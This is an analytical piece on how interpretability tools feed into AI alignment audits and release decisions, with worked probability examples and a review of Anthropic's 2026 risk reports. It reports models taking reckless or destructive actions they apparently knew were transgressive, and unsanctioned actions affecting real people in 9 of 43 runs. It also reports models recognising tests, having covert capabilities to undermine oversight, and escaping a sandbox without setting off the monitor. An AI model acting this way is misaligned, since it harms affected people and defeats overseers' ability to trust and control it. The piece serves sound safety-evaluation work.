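Internal tools can also help trace known misbehaviour to its cause. Here auditors already know which behaviour to explain, so they don't need the tool to search the whole model. They can test a proposed cause by changing it, as DeepMind did with the shutdown instructions, or by looking for it in the training data, as Anthropic did when Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. If the explanation is wrong, the behaviour continues after the change or the data contains nothing unusual.

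The cause of a model's misbehaviour can be hard to check even when the misbehaviour itself is certain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This affects what the developer should do next, because clearer instructions might help a model that had misunderstood its limits but not one that knowingly exceeded them. But the analyses could be detecting only that the situation resembled others in which people break rules.

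When auditors use an interpretability tool to check whether a model recognised a test, the two kinds of error have different consequences. If the tool wrongly reports that the model recognised the test, the developer discounts a good result and has to run a more realistic test. If the tool misses real awareness, the developer is no worse off than without it, unless they treat the lack of a detection as proof that the model believed the test was real.

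Anthropic has run this check on a large scale in its recent audits. As cheema explains, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count as ones in which awareness shaped a choice. These made up 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

Deciding whether to release a model also requires knowing how much its awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that noticed every test but behaved identically in real use would pose no problem for auditors. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was at least an attempt to measure the effect of awareness, by comparing how often the model misbehaved with and without the steering.

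Internal evidence can also strengthen or weaken an existing suspicion. Suppose a tool flags 50% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. If a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned before the test, a flag raises that chance to only about 9%. If other evidence has already raised the chance to 50%, a flag raises it to about 91%. A flag justifies more testing in the first case and might justify stopping a release in the second. If the tool doesn't flag the model in the second case, the chance of misalignment is still about 34%, so auditors can't conclude that the model is aligned.

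To certify a model as safe, auditors would have to rely on interpretability tools finding nothing wrong. No later step would correct a miss, because the auditors would stop looking and release the model.

### Two tests that miss different models

Internal tests can still lower the risk among models that pass, even if no single pass is conclusive. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned. A behavioural test catches 60% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore passes 40 misaligned models and 855 sound ones, and the chance that a model which passes is misaligned falls from 10% to

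40 ÷ (40 + 855) = 4.5%

The developers then run an internal test on the models that passed. This test also wrongly flags 5% of sound models, which leaves about 812 sound models. The remaining risk depends on how many of the 40 misaligned models the internal test catches.

| Share of the 40 that the internal test catches | Misaligned models left | Risk after passing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 2.4% |
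| A tenth | 36 | 4.2% |
| None | 40 | 4.7% |

A test that catches none of the 40 missed models slightly raises the risk among the remaining models, because it removes only sound ones. The test is useful as a filter only if it flags a larger share of the missed models than of the sound ones.

Developers cannot tell which row they are in from the internal test's overall catch rate. Suppose the test would catch 60 of the original 100 misaligned models. These might be 40 of the models that the behavioural test caught and 20 of those it missed, which gives a final risk of 2.4%. They might instead be 56 of the caught models and 4 of the missed ones, in which case the risk stays at 4.2%. A much weaker test that caught only 20 of the 100 would do as well as the test in the first case if the behavioural test had missed all 20.

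A tool that detected most model problems, which is Anthropic's goal for 2027, would add little if ordinary tests already found the same problems.

A behavioural test and a test that reads activations may miss the same models. A flaw that appears only with a certain kind of user, like some in AuditBench, may not show up in a model's answers to general questions or in its activations. Internal tools are more promising when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, since researchers can use them to look for that recognition. An adversarial model that knew about both tests would try to pass both, so a share measured on cooperative models would probably be too high.

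False alarms also limit the method. In the first row of the table, the internal test flags 20 misaligned models and about 43 sound ones, so roughly two alarms in three are false. In the second row, more than nine in ten are false. Developers could not practically discard every flagged model, so they would have to investigate the alarms, which takes time and can introduce further errors.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for leading models. Researchers could use auditing games to estimate the most important one by reporting what share of the flaws missed by black-box tools each white-box tool finds. An average success rate across all the models does not show this.

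### Internal evidence in Anthropic's release decisions

Anthropic publishes detailed arguments that its models are safe enough to use, and in early 2026 evidence from the models' internals was a small part of those arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as support for the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. The claim also rests on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work, the faithfulness of its written reasoning, and exercises with model organisms. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the interpretability investigations take up about a page.

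The August report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its argument is longer and has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside explanation of the report, identifies this claim as the most important. Several later claims depend on it. If a misaligned model could not hide its misalignment, Anthropic would probably have seen signs of severe misalignment, and it has not seen any.

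The strength of this argument depends on how often a misaligned model would leave evidence. If it would leave evidence 90% of the time, finding none lowers a 10% risk of misalignment to 1.1%. Passing an audit with a 90% catch rate and no false alarms would lower the risk by the same amount. If it would leave evidence only 30% of the time, the risk falls only to 7.2%.

Internal tools could support the first claim by showing that auditors can recover what a model tries to hide, but the evidence for this comes mostly from models with planted secrets. Anthropic says the report's limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale. The first limitation is more worrying in light of later evidence from AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5.2 managed more often than earlier models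 to escape a weakly protected sandbox without setting off the monitor.

The largest recent change in Anthropic's conclusion came from its models' behavior. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same reason. Three weeks later, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report.

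Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident with Mythos 5 when it published that report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which followed in October, says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The earlier alignment assessment, which included internal tools, had not led the company to expect this kind of behaviour strongly enough to rate the risk above "very low".

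Internal evidence now seems to matter most as a reason for caution. The readings of test awareness for Mythos 5.2 can make its good test results less convincing even if some of the readings are wrong. The Opus 4.6 report put interpretability to a more demanding use, to support a claim about something the model could not do. This is closer to using it to clear the model, and an overlooked problem would make the claim look stronger than it was.

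Anthropic combines the different kinds of evidence by judgement rather than by a formula, so it is hard to say how much weight each gets. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low, but describes the risk assessments in general as "a function of vibes". He means that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

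Outside reviewers have had few ways to check the evidence themselves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with only a report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence described, but they cannot rerun the internal tests or look for activations that Anthropic's tools misread. METR expects different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.
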